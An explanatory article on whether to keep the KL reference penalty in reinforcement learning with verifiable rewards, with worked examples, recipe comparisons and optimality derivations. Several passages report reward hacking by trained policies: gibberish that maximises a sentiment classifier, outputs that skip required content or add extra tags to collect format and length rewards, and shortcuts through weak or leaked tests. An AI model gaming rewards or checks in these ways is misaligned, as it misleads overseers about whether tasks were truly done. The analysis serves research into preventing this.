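# Dropping the KL Penalty in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards

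## What is the reference penalty in training on checked answers?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make right attempts more probable. Developers use RLVR for tasks such as mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, and it produced many of the models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The original training objective also included a penalty that grew as the model drifted away from a frozen earlier copy of itself. When a checker marks answers only as right or wrong, all right answers get the same score, and the penalty was the term in the objective that distinguished between them. Many recent recipes shrink this penalty or leave it out.

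### Outputs, checker and correct set

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. For a fixed prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete outputs, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) described language model training in these terms in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Current theory often simplifies further. In *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026) treat each complete response as a single choice with a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. This keeps the mathematics tractable, although real models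 still generate responses token by token.

The checker is usually simple. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two kinds. For mathematics, the model must put its final answer in a set format, such as a box, and a rule compares it with the known answer. For competition programming, the checker runs the code against prepared test cases. Neither checker evaluates the reasoning that led to the answer. A second reward, for keeping to the required format, has the same weight as the accuracy reward.

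For a given prompt, the correct set is all the outputs that the checker accepts. The policy's success rate, *p*, is the total probability it assigns to that set. Its relative weights are how it divides that probability among the outputs in the set. Two policies can have the same success rate but very different relative weights.

In a small example, one prompt, such as a quadratic equation, has only three possible outputs. Output A factors the equation and reaches the right number. Output B completes the square and reaches the same number. The third output makes a sign error. The reference model, the frozen copy used to measure drift, gives A a probability of 0.12, B 0.06 and the wrong output 0.82. Its success rate is therefore 0.18, and within the correct set A has two thirds of the weight and B one third. A real correct set holds an enormous number of texts, most of them trivially different,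 but three outputs are enough for nearly everything that follows.

### One step of GRPO

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a variant of the older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that needs fewer computing resources. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what an attempt should score. GRPO drops that network and compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same prompt.

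At the start of a step, the current policy, called the old policy for the rest of the step, generates a group of outputs for each prompt. *DeepSeekMath* uses groups of 64, and *DeepSeek-R1* uses groups of 16. In the example, suppose the group size is ten and training has just started, so the old policy equals the reference. On average, 1.8 of the ten outputs will be correct. Suppose A appears once, B once and the wrong output eight times.

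The checker then scores the group, giving two 1s and eight 0s. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Each output's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Each correct output gets an advantage of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. A and B get the same advantage because the calculation uses nothing about them except that they passed.

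If every sample in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from those rewards. In the example, all ten samples are wrong about 14 per cent of the time (0.82 to the tenth power). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the more general point that a group with nearly uniform scores adds almost nothing to the gradient, however many of its outputs were wrong.

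Last comes the update. Let ρ be the ratio of an output's probability under the policy being trained to its probability under the old policy. Written over whole outputs, as *DeepSeek-R1* writes it, GRPO maximises the average over the group of

$$\min\big(\rho_i a_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,a_i\big) \;-\; \beta\,\text{KL}(\text{policy}, \text{reference})$$

The first term raises the probability of outputs with positive advantage and lowers it for the rest, within limits set by ε. The second term is the reference penalty, and β sets its strength. In earlier training on human feedback, developers subtracted the penalty from the reward at each token. *DeepSeekMath* moved it from the reward to a separate term in the objective to avoid complicating the calculation of advantages.

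### The clip is a different restraint

The reference penalty and the clip both restrain the policy, so they are easy to confuse. The clip comes from PPO. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives ε = 0.2 as an example. With that value, the objective stops rewarding an increase in a correct output's probability, or a decrease in a wrong output's, once the change exceeds 20 per cent. If a correct output becomes less likely or a wrong one more likely, the change still counts in full. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with this clip and −0.39 with no restraint. One task accounted for the negative average.

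The clip measures change from the policy that produced the current samples, which is replaced at every round of sampling. If each round raised A's probability by the full 20 per cent the clip allows, that probability would climb from 0.12 to about 0.89 in eleven rounds. The reference penalty measures the accumulated distance from a fixed model, so it would grow throughout those eleven rounds.

In some set-ups the clip does nothing. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that at the start of an update every ratio equals 1, well inside the limits. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update after each round of sampling, so its clip never took effect and the penalty, at β = 0.04, was the only working restraint in the objective. *DeepSeek-R1* used a lower β of 0.001. For the first reinforcement learning stage of the main model, it also used a clip of ε = 10, which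 lets an output or token become eleven times as probable before the limit applies.

In practice, the two restraints overlap. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that PPO indirectly slows a policy's drift from its starting point by limiting how much it changes each round. The reference can also change during training. In the 10,400-step run that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, the developers replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. A penalty of this kind slows the drift without tying the final model to the original one. One variant of PPO has its own KL penalty, but that penalty is also measured against the old policy, not the reference.

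### KL divergence in both directions

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outputs,

$$\text{KL}(P, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

KL(P, Q) is zero when the distributions P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. The average is over outputs drawn from P, so swapping P and Q changes the value. The reference penalty uses KL(policy, reference), which is called the reverse KL. The forward KL is KL(reference, policy).

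In the example, training might produce either of two policies with a success rate of 0.9. One keeps A twice as likely as B, and the other no longer produces B.

| Distribution | A | B | Wrong | KL(policy, reference) | KL(reference, policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-to-one policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.24 | 1.44 |
| A-only policy | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.60 | infinite |

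With natural logarithms, the reverse KL for the two-to-one policy is 0.60 log 5 + 0.30 log 5 + 0.10 log(0.10/0.82), or 0.97 + 0.48 − 0.21 = 1.24. The A-only policy has a higher reverse KL, 1.60, but it is still finite because the average is over the policy's own outputs, so an output the policy never produces drops out. The forward KL averages over the reference's outputs instead. B makes up 6 per cent of those and the A-only policy never produces it, so the average includes the logarithm of 0.06/0 and the forward KL is infinite.

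This is the usual contrast between the two directions of KL. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert calls the forward KL mass-covering, since it forces a model to keep some probability wherever the target has some. He calls the reverse KL mode-seeking, since it penalizes a model only for what it produces. The reference penalty can therefore discourage a model from abandoning B, but it does not prevent it.

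Nobody can sum over every possible text, so GRPO estimates the reverse KL from its samples. For each sample, it takes the ratio of the reference's probability to the policy's, subtracts the logarithm of that ratio, and subtracts 1. The result is never negative. Over the policy's outputs, the ratio averages 1 and cancels the −1, leaving the KL divergence. In the two-to-one policy, a correct output contributes 0.81 and the wrong one 5.10, so the average is again 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 5.10 = 1.24.

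### Why the penalty began with learned reward models

The reference penalty predates training on checked answers. According to Lambert, researchers used KL control on dialogue agents in 2017, before large language models. Ziegler and colleagues introduced it to training language models on human feedback, where no program could check whether an output was good. They asked people to choose the best of four outputs, trained a reward model to predict the choices, and trained the policy to score well with the reward model. They subtracted from the score β times the logarithm of the ratio between the output's probability under the policy and its probability under the original model, which on average is β times the reverse KL.

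They gave three reasons for the penalty. It kept the policy in the region where the reward model's scores were meaningful. It kept the text coherent and on topic, which the people judging style had not been asked to assess. It also worked as an entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability over many outputs. To show what happened without the penalty, they trained a policy to maximise the score of a classifier for positive sentiment. The policy reached a mean score equivalent to 99.97 per cent positive by writing gibberish. Their printed samples, two continuations for each of three unrelated story openings, are all the same string. Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus made the strings vary, but they were still gibberish.

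That experiment failed in two ways: the policy collapsed onto one output, and it could exploit the reward. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives a separate reason for using the penalty against each failure. The penalty deters the policy from "collapsing to a single mode", and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

The second purpose got most of the attention. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the regime in which raising the proxy score strictly lowers the true score. Gao and colleagues measured this effect by using a large reward model in place of human judgement and training smaller reward models to imitate the large one. When they trained a policy against one of the smaller models, the true score, given by the large model, first rose and then fell as the policy moved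 away from its starting point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still justifies the penalty on the grounds that policies exploit errors in the reward model.

The penalty is popular, but it is less clear how well it guards against this. When Gao and colleagues varied β, the true score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, much like ending the run early. They warn that the result may be sensitive to other training settings.

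RLVR inherited the penalty from this setting. *Tulu 3* (2024), which gave the method its name, kept the human-feedback objective, including the KL term, but replaced the reward model with a verification function. *DeepSeekMath*, though influential in RLVR, still used a learned reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because its developers had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. Policies can exploit flaws in checkers too, but Lambert considers verifiable rewards much less prone to over-optimisation and links this to the penalty's shrinking role.

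That addresses one of the two purposes that Stiennon and colleagues named, but an accurate checker does not prevent collapse within the correct set. In the example, at β = 0.04, the two-to-one policy scores 0.9 − 0.04 × 1.24 = 0.850 and the A-only policy scores 0.9 − 0.04 × 1.60 = 0.836. The penalty slightly favours the policy that kept the reference's relative weights. At β = 0 both score 0.9, as does a policy whose only correct answer is B, produced 90 per cent of the time.

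Removing the penalty raises two questions. The first is which policies are optimal under the objective that remains. The second is whether training favours some of those policies over others, since it starts from the reference and moves by small steps. For example, if the reference produces A twice as often as B, does the trained model do the same?

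## Which recipes drop the penalty, and does it help?

Some developers drop the reference penalty to let long reasoning move away from the reference, and some want faster learning. Others think a checker is hard to exploit and see less need for a safeguard, or they lack the memory to hold a reference model. The reasons developers give are mostly unrelated to how a policy divides its probability among correct answers, and the evidence for them is uneven. In the most detailed comparison, removing a constant penalty raised scores on the trained kind of task but reduced general ability somewhat. A more selective penalty did better on the trained task than either keeping the constant penalty or removing it.

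### How β went to zero

β started out as a moving quantity. Ziegler and colleagues chose a target for the KL divergence and let a controller adjust β to reach it. Lambert gives the rule as

$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

If the KL divergence was 50 per cent above its target, clipping reduced the error from 0.5 to 0.2, and β rose by 2 per cent. Runs with different random seeds ended at about the same KL divergence, which made them easier to compare. Developers later went back to small fixed values of β, such as 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*.

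Within months of DeepSeek-R1's release, several teams had set β to zero. In *Q&A 3*, a set of answers to viewers of his course, Lambert lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, Skywork-OR1, Mistral AI's Magistral model, and DAPO, an open-source training system that changed several parts of GRPO. DAPO's developers removed the penalty so that the model could explore while producing long chains of reasoning.

The larger open-weight developers followed in 2026. The GLM-5 team wrote that they removed the KL penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Lambert found no mention of KL in the reinforcement learning objective in K3's report, and he says frontier developers leave the penalty out by default without saying so.

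Smaller teams also dropped the penalty. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 2 to 27 billion parameters to carry out command-line tasks. *Aryabhata 2* (Rastogi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model for Indian entrance exams. *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) taught a small reasoning model to choose how long to reason.

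Other teams kept the penalty. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, used a β of 0.0001 for questions about filmed rooms. Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *APO*, varied the penalty's strength with the difficulty of the question. *APO* also describes two recipes for image-and-text models that change the penalty during training. MM-Eureka adds it only in a second stage, and OThink-MR1 raises it as training goes on. Lambert notes that open-instruct, the library Ivison and colleagues built on, still has a fixed β of 0.05 in its code.

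In the table, the entries for DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero, Skywork-OR1, Magistral, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 follow Lambert. A dash means that he gives no reason.

| Recipe | Date | β | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | February 2024 | 0.04 | Kept from training on human feedback |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 0.001 | Kept as part of the GRPO objective |
| DAPO | March 2025 | none | Long reasoning needs room to explore |
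| Open-Reasoner-Zero | March 2025 | 0 | — |
| Liao and colleagues | April 2025 | 0.0001 | Kept because training collapsed at 0 |
| Skywork-OR1 | May 2025 | 0 | — |
| Magistral | 2025 | 0 | — |
| Hong and colleagues | June 2025 | varies | Kept to retain general skills, eased on hard questions |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | none | Faster improvement |
| Aryabhata 2 | May 2026 | none | Policy and reference did not fit in memory |
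| TMax | June 2026 | 0 | A small penalty lowered the reward |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | none | — |
| Kassenaar and colleagues | August 2026 | 0 | The model must learn behaviour the base model rarely shows |

### Room to move away from the reference

One argument for dropping the penalty is that reasoning must move far from the reference, but the strength of this argument depends partly on β. Kassenaar and colleagues wanted a 1.5-billion-parameter model to begin each response with one of three labels, NoThink, Short or Long, and then reason for a matching length. The base model never produced such a label unprompted. Suppose it gave the labels a combined probability of one in a million, and the trained policy always used one. The label alone would then add at least log(1,000,000), or 13.8, to the reverse KL. At β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, this would add 0.55 to the penalty, more than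 half the reward for a correct answer. At β = 0.001, the value in *DeepSeek-R1*, it would add 0.014. The argument is therefore much stronger against the first value than the second, where the penalty is very small.

Kassenaar and colleagues set β to zero because they expected any anchor to the base model to hinder this kind of exploration. After 90 training steps on competition mathematics, the mean response length had fallen from 4,796 tokens to 2,811. Accuracy on held-out problems was 0.782, compared with 0.796 for the base model. Dropping the penalty was not enough to get the model to produce the labels, because a policy learns only from outputs it samples. The team therefore forced some responses into each mode for the first steps of training. They also had to add a correction to the advantages to keep the policy from settling on a single mode.

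Hong and colleagues tested the argument more directly. If the reference nearly always gets a question wrong, it gives any correct response a low probability. The penalty then holds the policy back on exactly the responses from which it has most to learn. Their remedy was to weaken the penalty on correct responses to hard questions. If a fraction *d* of the sampled group is wrong, they multiply β for each correct response by

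$$f(d) = 1 - e^{\,e(d-1)}$$

With eight responses sampled per question, each correct response carries 74 per cent of the usual KL penalty when four responses are wrong. When seven are wrong, the one correct response carries 29 per cent. Wrong responses always carry the full penalty.

They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that takes images and text, on about 20,000 questions. They tested it on MathVista and MathVerse, two benchmarks of math problems with pictures. The four middle columns cover parts of MathVista.

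| Training | Textbook questions | Arithmetic | Statistics | Visual questions | MathVista overall | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 51.0 | 73.8 | 47.5 | 57.8 | 35.0 |
| No penalty | 58.9 | 61.8 | 78.1 | 54.7 | 64.1 | 38.9 |
| Constant penalty | 58.2 | 61.7 | 69.4 | 55.3 | 60.5 | 37.5 |
| Penalty eased on hard questions | 65.2 | 60.9 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 66.1 | 40.1 |

Removing the constant penalty gained 3.6 points on MathVista and 1.4 on MathVerse. Easing it on hard questions instead gained another 2.0 and 1.2 points. These results support the view that a constant penalty limits a policy where the reference model is weak, but not the view that removing the penalty everywhere is best.

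The overall scores make the result look more robust than it is. On three of the four parts of MathVista, the runs with no penalty and with a constant penalty scored within 0.7 points of each other. Nearly all the difference comes from the fourth part, statistics, where the constant penalty left the model worse than it was before training. Hong and colleagues give a single score per setting, so it is hard to tell whether the difference comes from the penalty or from chance variation between runs. The benefit of easing the penalty also depends on the curve. With a straight line instead of the exponential, the best MathVista score was 63.5, slightly below the run with no penalty, and with a cubic curve it was 64.6.

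### Faster learning and forgetting

The GLM-5 team's reason was speed, and the training curves of Hong and colleagues fit it. Without the penalty, their model improved faster over the first steps, but its MathVista score later declined, while the model with the constant penalty kept improving slowly. The 66.1 for the eased penalty in the table above is the highest score that model reached during training, and the other figures are probably peaks too. A team that stopped at the best checkpoint would therefore see the gain from dropping the penalty, but one that trained for a fixed number of steps might see less of it, or none.

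Hong and colleagues attribute the decline to forgetting, meaning that the policy lost knowledge the reference had as it moved away from it. On general questions about images, the model with the constant penalty consistently did better than the one without, although it was worse at reasoning. This is the clearest evidence here that dropping the penalty does harm, but it comes from one small model.

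Ivison and colleagues saw no such loss on the other tasks they tried. They trained Qwen 3.5 9B on command-line tasks with β = 0, then tested it on repairing bugs in real software and on competition mathematics. The share of bugs it fixed rose from 46.2 to 55.3 per cent. Its score on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 72.2 to 93.3 per cent when it could use the terminal. These results show that training without the penalty need not make a model worse at other tasks. However, the model could use the same tools and methods in these tests as in training, so the tests were closer to its training tasks than general image questions were to the mathematics Hong and colleagues trained on.

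Lambert describes a public run in which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained at β = 0 for about a million episodes. Its reward climbed throughout, while its KL divergence from the reference rose and then fluctuated without growing out of control. One possible reason is that training on a policy's own samples already favours solutions close to the starting model. Lambert is also optimistic about forgetting in general. He says his team found during the Tulu 3 project that models learned mathematics from checked answers without getting worse at unrelated tasks, but *Tulu 3* kept the KL term, so this finding isn't evidence of what happens without it.

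### How hard is it to exploit a checker?

Lambert's view that checkers are much harder to over-optimise than learned reward models seems right for maths problems with one known answer. It is less convincing when someone has to write a new checker for every task.

The command-line tasks in *Tmax* are of this kind. Ivison and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write the tasks and their tests, then had OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol classify 14,601 of the tasks. It labelled 76.4 per cent of the tests too weak to confirm that a model had completed the task. In another 10.9 per cent of cases, the answer or the tests were already in files visible to the model. Only 7.7 per cent of the tasks had no apparent problem.

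Ivison and colleagues had GPT 5.6 Sol repair 12,440 of the tasks and discarded 1,036 others. Qwen 3.5 9B scored 65.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench Lite, a benchmark of similar tasks, after training on the repaired set, compared with 59.8 per cent after training on the unrepaired set. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, the scores were 29.6 and 27.3 per cent respectively, a difference not much larger than the standard errors. The team thinks the repairs helped because the model could rely less on shortcuts.

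Policies probably exploit checkers, at least when the checkers are weak, but the KL penalty would not necessarily stop them. Liao and colleagues rewarded a model for putting a description of the video inside one pair of tags and an answer inside another. The policy sometimes left out the description and still collected the format reward. When the team added a reward for length, some outputs simply contained extra tags. The team's standard KL penalty, with a β of 0.0001, was evidently too weak to prevent this.

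Rastogi and colleagues dropped the penalty entirely and had a milder problem. When they rewarded only correct answers, their model often gave the answer straight after its reasoning, with too little explanation for a student. They added a second reward for the length of the final answer and for its share of the whole output.

All three teams tried to fix the problem by changing the reward or the checker rather than β. That seems sensible, since Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty acted much like stopping the run early. The claim that checkers are hard to exploit is too general, but the penalty may not have offered much protection against exploitation anyway.

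### Memory

When training updates every weight, the KL penalty requires a second model, the reference, that is as large as the policy. The reference also has to process every sampled output so that the trainer can compare the probabilities the two models assign to it. Rastogi and colleagues dropped the penalty because the two models together didn't fit in the memory of their two H100 GPUs.

This reason is less compelling because they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to some of the layers. Only 32 million of the model's 21 billion parameters were trainable, about 0.15 per cent. Switching off the added matrices restores the starting model, so the network could have served as its own reference. That would have required an extra pass over each output, but no second copy of the weights. Dropping the penalty saves much more memory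 for teams that train all the weights.

### Collapse without the penalty

Liao and colleagues give the strongest warning against setting β to 0. They trained Qwen2-VL models of 2 and 7 billion parameters to judge distances, sizes and directions in videos of rooms. They found that training easily collapsed without the penalty, and that a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this.

Liao and colleagues' evidence is a plot of the reward for keeping to the required format. The plot must come from a different set-up than their best models, which were trained with a simpler prompt and no format reward. With the simpler prompt, the 2-billion-parameter model improved from 23.3 to 35.4 on their benchmark. They suspect that the collapse may be specific to this kind of problem.

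Even such a small β may matter because GRPO's estimate of the KL divergence includes the ratio of the reference's probability to the policy's. If an output is 10,000 times less likely under the policy than under the reference, the estimate is about 10,000 on the rare occasions when the policy samples it. Multiplying by a β of 0.0001 gives a penalty of about 1, which is as large as a typical advantage. For an output that is half as likely under the policy, the same β gives a penalty of about 0.00003. A tiny β might therefore have almost no effect in ordinary training but still discourage the policy from making the reference's outputs extremely unlikely.

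Lambert, one of the *Tmax* project's authors, reports that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. The team chose β = 0. He gives no figures for the trade-off.

Many of Ivison and colleagues' runs collapsed after about 300 steps. In response, they stored the model's last layer at higher numerical precision and sampled 32 outputs per prompt, because groups of 8 had been more prone to collapse in early experiments. They also made the machines that ran the tasks more reliable. They were surprised that this last change could determine whether a run collapsed at 300 steps or trained smoothly up to 1,000.

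Rastogi and colleagues trained without a KL penalty for about 6,000 steps. When progress stalled, they averaged the weights of several earlier checkpoints to reduce instability. Long runs at β = 0 are possible, but teams that do them tend to stabilize training in other ways.

### Limits on drift from the sampling policy

The fixes in *Tmax* mostly address a kind of drift that the reference penalty does not measure, between the policy being trained and the policy that produced the samples. GRPO needs these two policies to stay close. In large systems, they differ even before any learning takes place, because one program generates outputs quickly and another computes the updates. Small numerical differences between the programs can give the same token slightly different probabilities from the same weights. Ivison and colleagues also let generation and training run at the same time, so a sample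 could come from a policy up to four steps old.

Long runs with tools make this worse. In *Tmax*, the model issues a command, reads the result and issues another, up to 64 times, and the transcript can reach 65,536 tokens. If the training program gave every token a probability just 0.01 per cent higher than the sampling program did, the two probabilities for a full-length transcript would differ by a factor of about 700. Long tasks also leave more time for the policy to change before they finish.

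According to Lambert, instability in *Tmax* increased beyond 10 turns and was absent below 5. He concludes that drift from the sampling policy, rather than from the starting model, now limits training. Developers have accordingly switched from limiting drift from the starting model to limiting drift from the sampling policy.

PPO's clip already limits drift from the sampling policy, but it depends only on the ratio between the current and sampling policies' probabilities for a token. Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), the method in *Tmax*, instead measures how much probability has moved. It groups all tokens except the sampled one together, so the distance between the two policies at each step is the absolute difference between their probabilities for the sampled token. Ivison and colleagues set the limit at 0.1 and leave tokens beyond it out of the update. Two invented tokens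 show how this differs from a clip with ε = 0.2.

| Token | Probability when sampled | Probability in training | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 3.00 | 0.0002 |
| Common | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.15 |

The rare token's ratio is far outside the clip's range of 0.8 to 1.2, although hardly any probability has moved. The common token's ratio is inside the range, although the policy has moved 15 per cent of its probability elsewhere. DPPO would keep the rare token and leave out the common one. Ivison and colleagues found DPPO more stable than GRPO in early trials.

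IcePop leaves out a token when the ratio of the training program's probability to the sampling program's falls outside a set window. Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, credits the method to the Ling Team in 2025. Lambert lists it among the methods of GLM-5 and says that Kimi K3 limits the logarithm of the ratio to an interval for the same purpose. Both models therefore come from recipes that dropped the reference penalty but kept another kind of restraint.

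Kaddour measured how much a limit of this kind can matter by training a small transformer from scratch to reverse sequences of binary tokens, with a reward only if the whole sequence was right. There was no earlier model to serve as a reference, so the KL penalty, with β = 0.04, measured the distance from the policy that had produced the current samples. The table gives the percentage of sequences with at least one mistake after training with GRPO.

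| Sequence length | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 14.5 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 50.4 |
| Without it | 66.6 | 92.5 | over 95 | over 95 |

Part of the explanation is that rewards were rare and each batch of samples was reused for several updates. At the start, a random guess at a seven-token sequence has a 1 in 128 chance of being right, so most groups of eight contain no correct output and their advantages are all zero. Once the few groups with a correct output have moved the policy, the penalty still acts on the other groups and pulls the policy back towards the one that produced the samples.

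Kaddour checked this by removing groups with uniform scores from the calculation. In a version with eight tokens and 32 attempts per prompt, the error rose from 6.3 to 29.7 per cent. In recipes with no KL term, such groups have no effect on the model's update, and Ivison and colleagues discard them.

These figures are dramatic, but they come from a tiny model with no prior knowledge. They support staying close to the sampling policy when reusing samples, but they provide little evidence about staying close to a pretrained reference.

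When each batch is drawn from the current policy, even the clip that limits each update may be unnecessary. In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) removed the clip in this setting but kept the reference penalty. They trained three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 1,800 school mathematics problems. Average scores on five English-language mathematics benchmarks were 0.1 to 1.0 points higher than with ordinary GRPO. On two Chinese benchmarks, two of the models gained more than 3 points and the third lost 3.5.

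Like the clip, DPPO and IcePop don't prevent the relative weights of correct responses from drifting over training. They compare the policy with a recent version of itself, so a policy that produces correct response A twice as often as correct response B could end up producing only A through a series of small steps, each within the allowed limits.

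## What is optimal with the penalty, with a vanishing one and with none?

For any positive β, however small, the optimal policy keeps the reference's relative probabilities among correct answers. If the reference is twice as likely to write correct answer A as correct answer B, so is the optimal policy. At β = 0, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, whether it writes only A, only B or a mixture of the two. These results assume that a policy can assign any probability to any output. They don't establish whether a real network can represent the optimum or which policy training reaches.

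### The optimum for a positive β

For one prompt, let r(y) be the reward for output y. The penalised objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Its optimum comes from multiplying each output's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

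To check this, take any policy π and write out its KL divergence from the proposed optimum:

$$\text{KL}(\pi, \pi_\beta) = \text{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] + \log Z$$

Multiplying by −β and rearranging gives

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi, \pi_\beta)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals the proposed optimum and negative otherwise, so the proposed optimum is the only best policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof and credits the result to earlier work. *Beyond Normalization* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) states the same formula for training on checked answers.

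With rewards of 1 and 0, every correct output gets the multiplier exp(1/β) and every wrong one gets 1. At β = 1, A goes from 0.12 to 0.326 and B from 0.06 to 0.163, while the wrong output stays at 0.82. Dividing all three values by their total, 1.309, gives the second row below.

| β | A | B | Wrong | Success rate | KL(policy, reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.120 | 0.060 | 0.820 | 0.180 | 0 |
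| 1 | 0.249 | 0.125 | 0.626 | 0.374 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.615 | 0.308 | 0.077 | 0.923 | 1.33 |
| 0.04 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | almost 1 | 1.71 |

A is twice as likely as B in every row because both get the same multiplier. Another way to see this is to split the KL divergence into parts. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does so for the forward KL, and the reverse KL splits in the same way:

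$$\text{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \text{KL}_{\text{right/wrong}} + p\,\text{KL}_{\text{correct}} + (1-p)\,\text{KL}_{\text{wrong}}$$

The first part compares only the two success rates. The other two compare how the policy and the reference divide their probability among correct outputs and among wrong ones. The reward depends only on *p*, so changing the relative weights within either group adds to the penalty without raising the reward. For example, the A-only policy with a success rate of 0.9 had a KL divergence of 1.60, which is the two-to-one policy's 1.24 plus 0.9 × ln 1.5.

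### What β controls

Among equally rewarded outputs, β therefore affects only the total probability of success:

$$p_\beta = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p_{\text{ref}}}$$

With the penalty, the optimal policy's odds of success are exp(1/β) times the reference model's. *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) uses the same formula with a teacher model in place of the reference.

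Dymetman solves the formula for the β that produces a chosen success rate. For an optimal success rate of 90 per cent, β should be about 0.23 if the reference succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. If the reference succeeds 90 per cent of the time, no finite β is large enough, because any finite penalty has an optimum above 90 per cent. The same β can therefore produce different optimal success rates for different prompts and models. Dymetman suggests choosing a target success rate instead of β, though developers would have to estimate the reference's success rate.

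Developers use much lower values of β than these. At β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the multiplier is about 72 billion. If the reference solved a problem once in a million attempts, the optimal policy would fail only about 14 times in a million. This weakens the argument that reasoning needs room to move away from the reference, because a penalty of this size hardly limits where the best policy ends up, though it may slow the movement there.

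### A vanishing penalty

As β approaches zero, the optimal success rate approaches 1 and the relative weights of the correct outputs stay the same. The limit is the reference policy conditioned on success, which gives wrong outputs zero probability and rescales the rest to sum to 1. In the example, A gets 0.12/0.18, or two thirds, and B gets one third.

Dymetman proves that, of all the distributions that produce only correct outputs, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the reference. This follows from the split above. When *p* = 1, the part that compares success rates is −ln 0.18, or about 1.71 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), and the part for wrong outputs is zero. The part for correct outputs is zero only when the policy keeps the reference's relative weights among them, so any other fully correct policy has a larger divergence.

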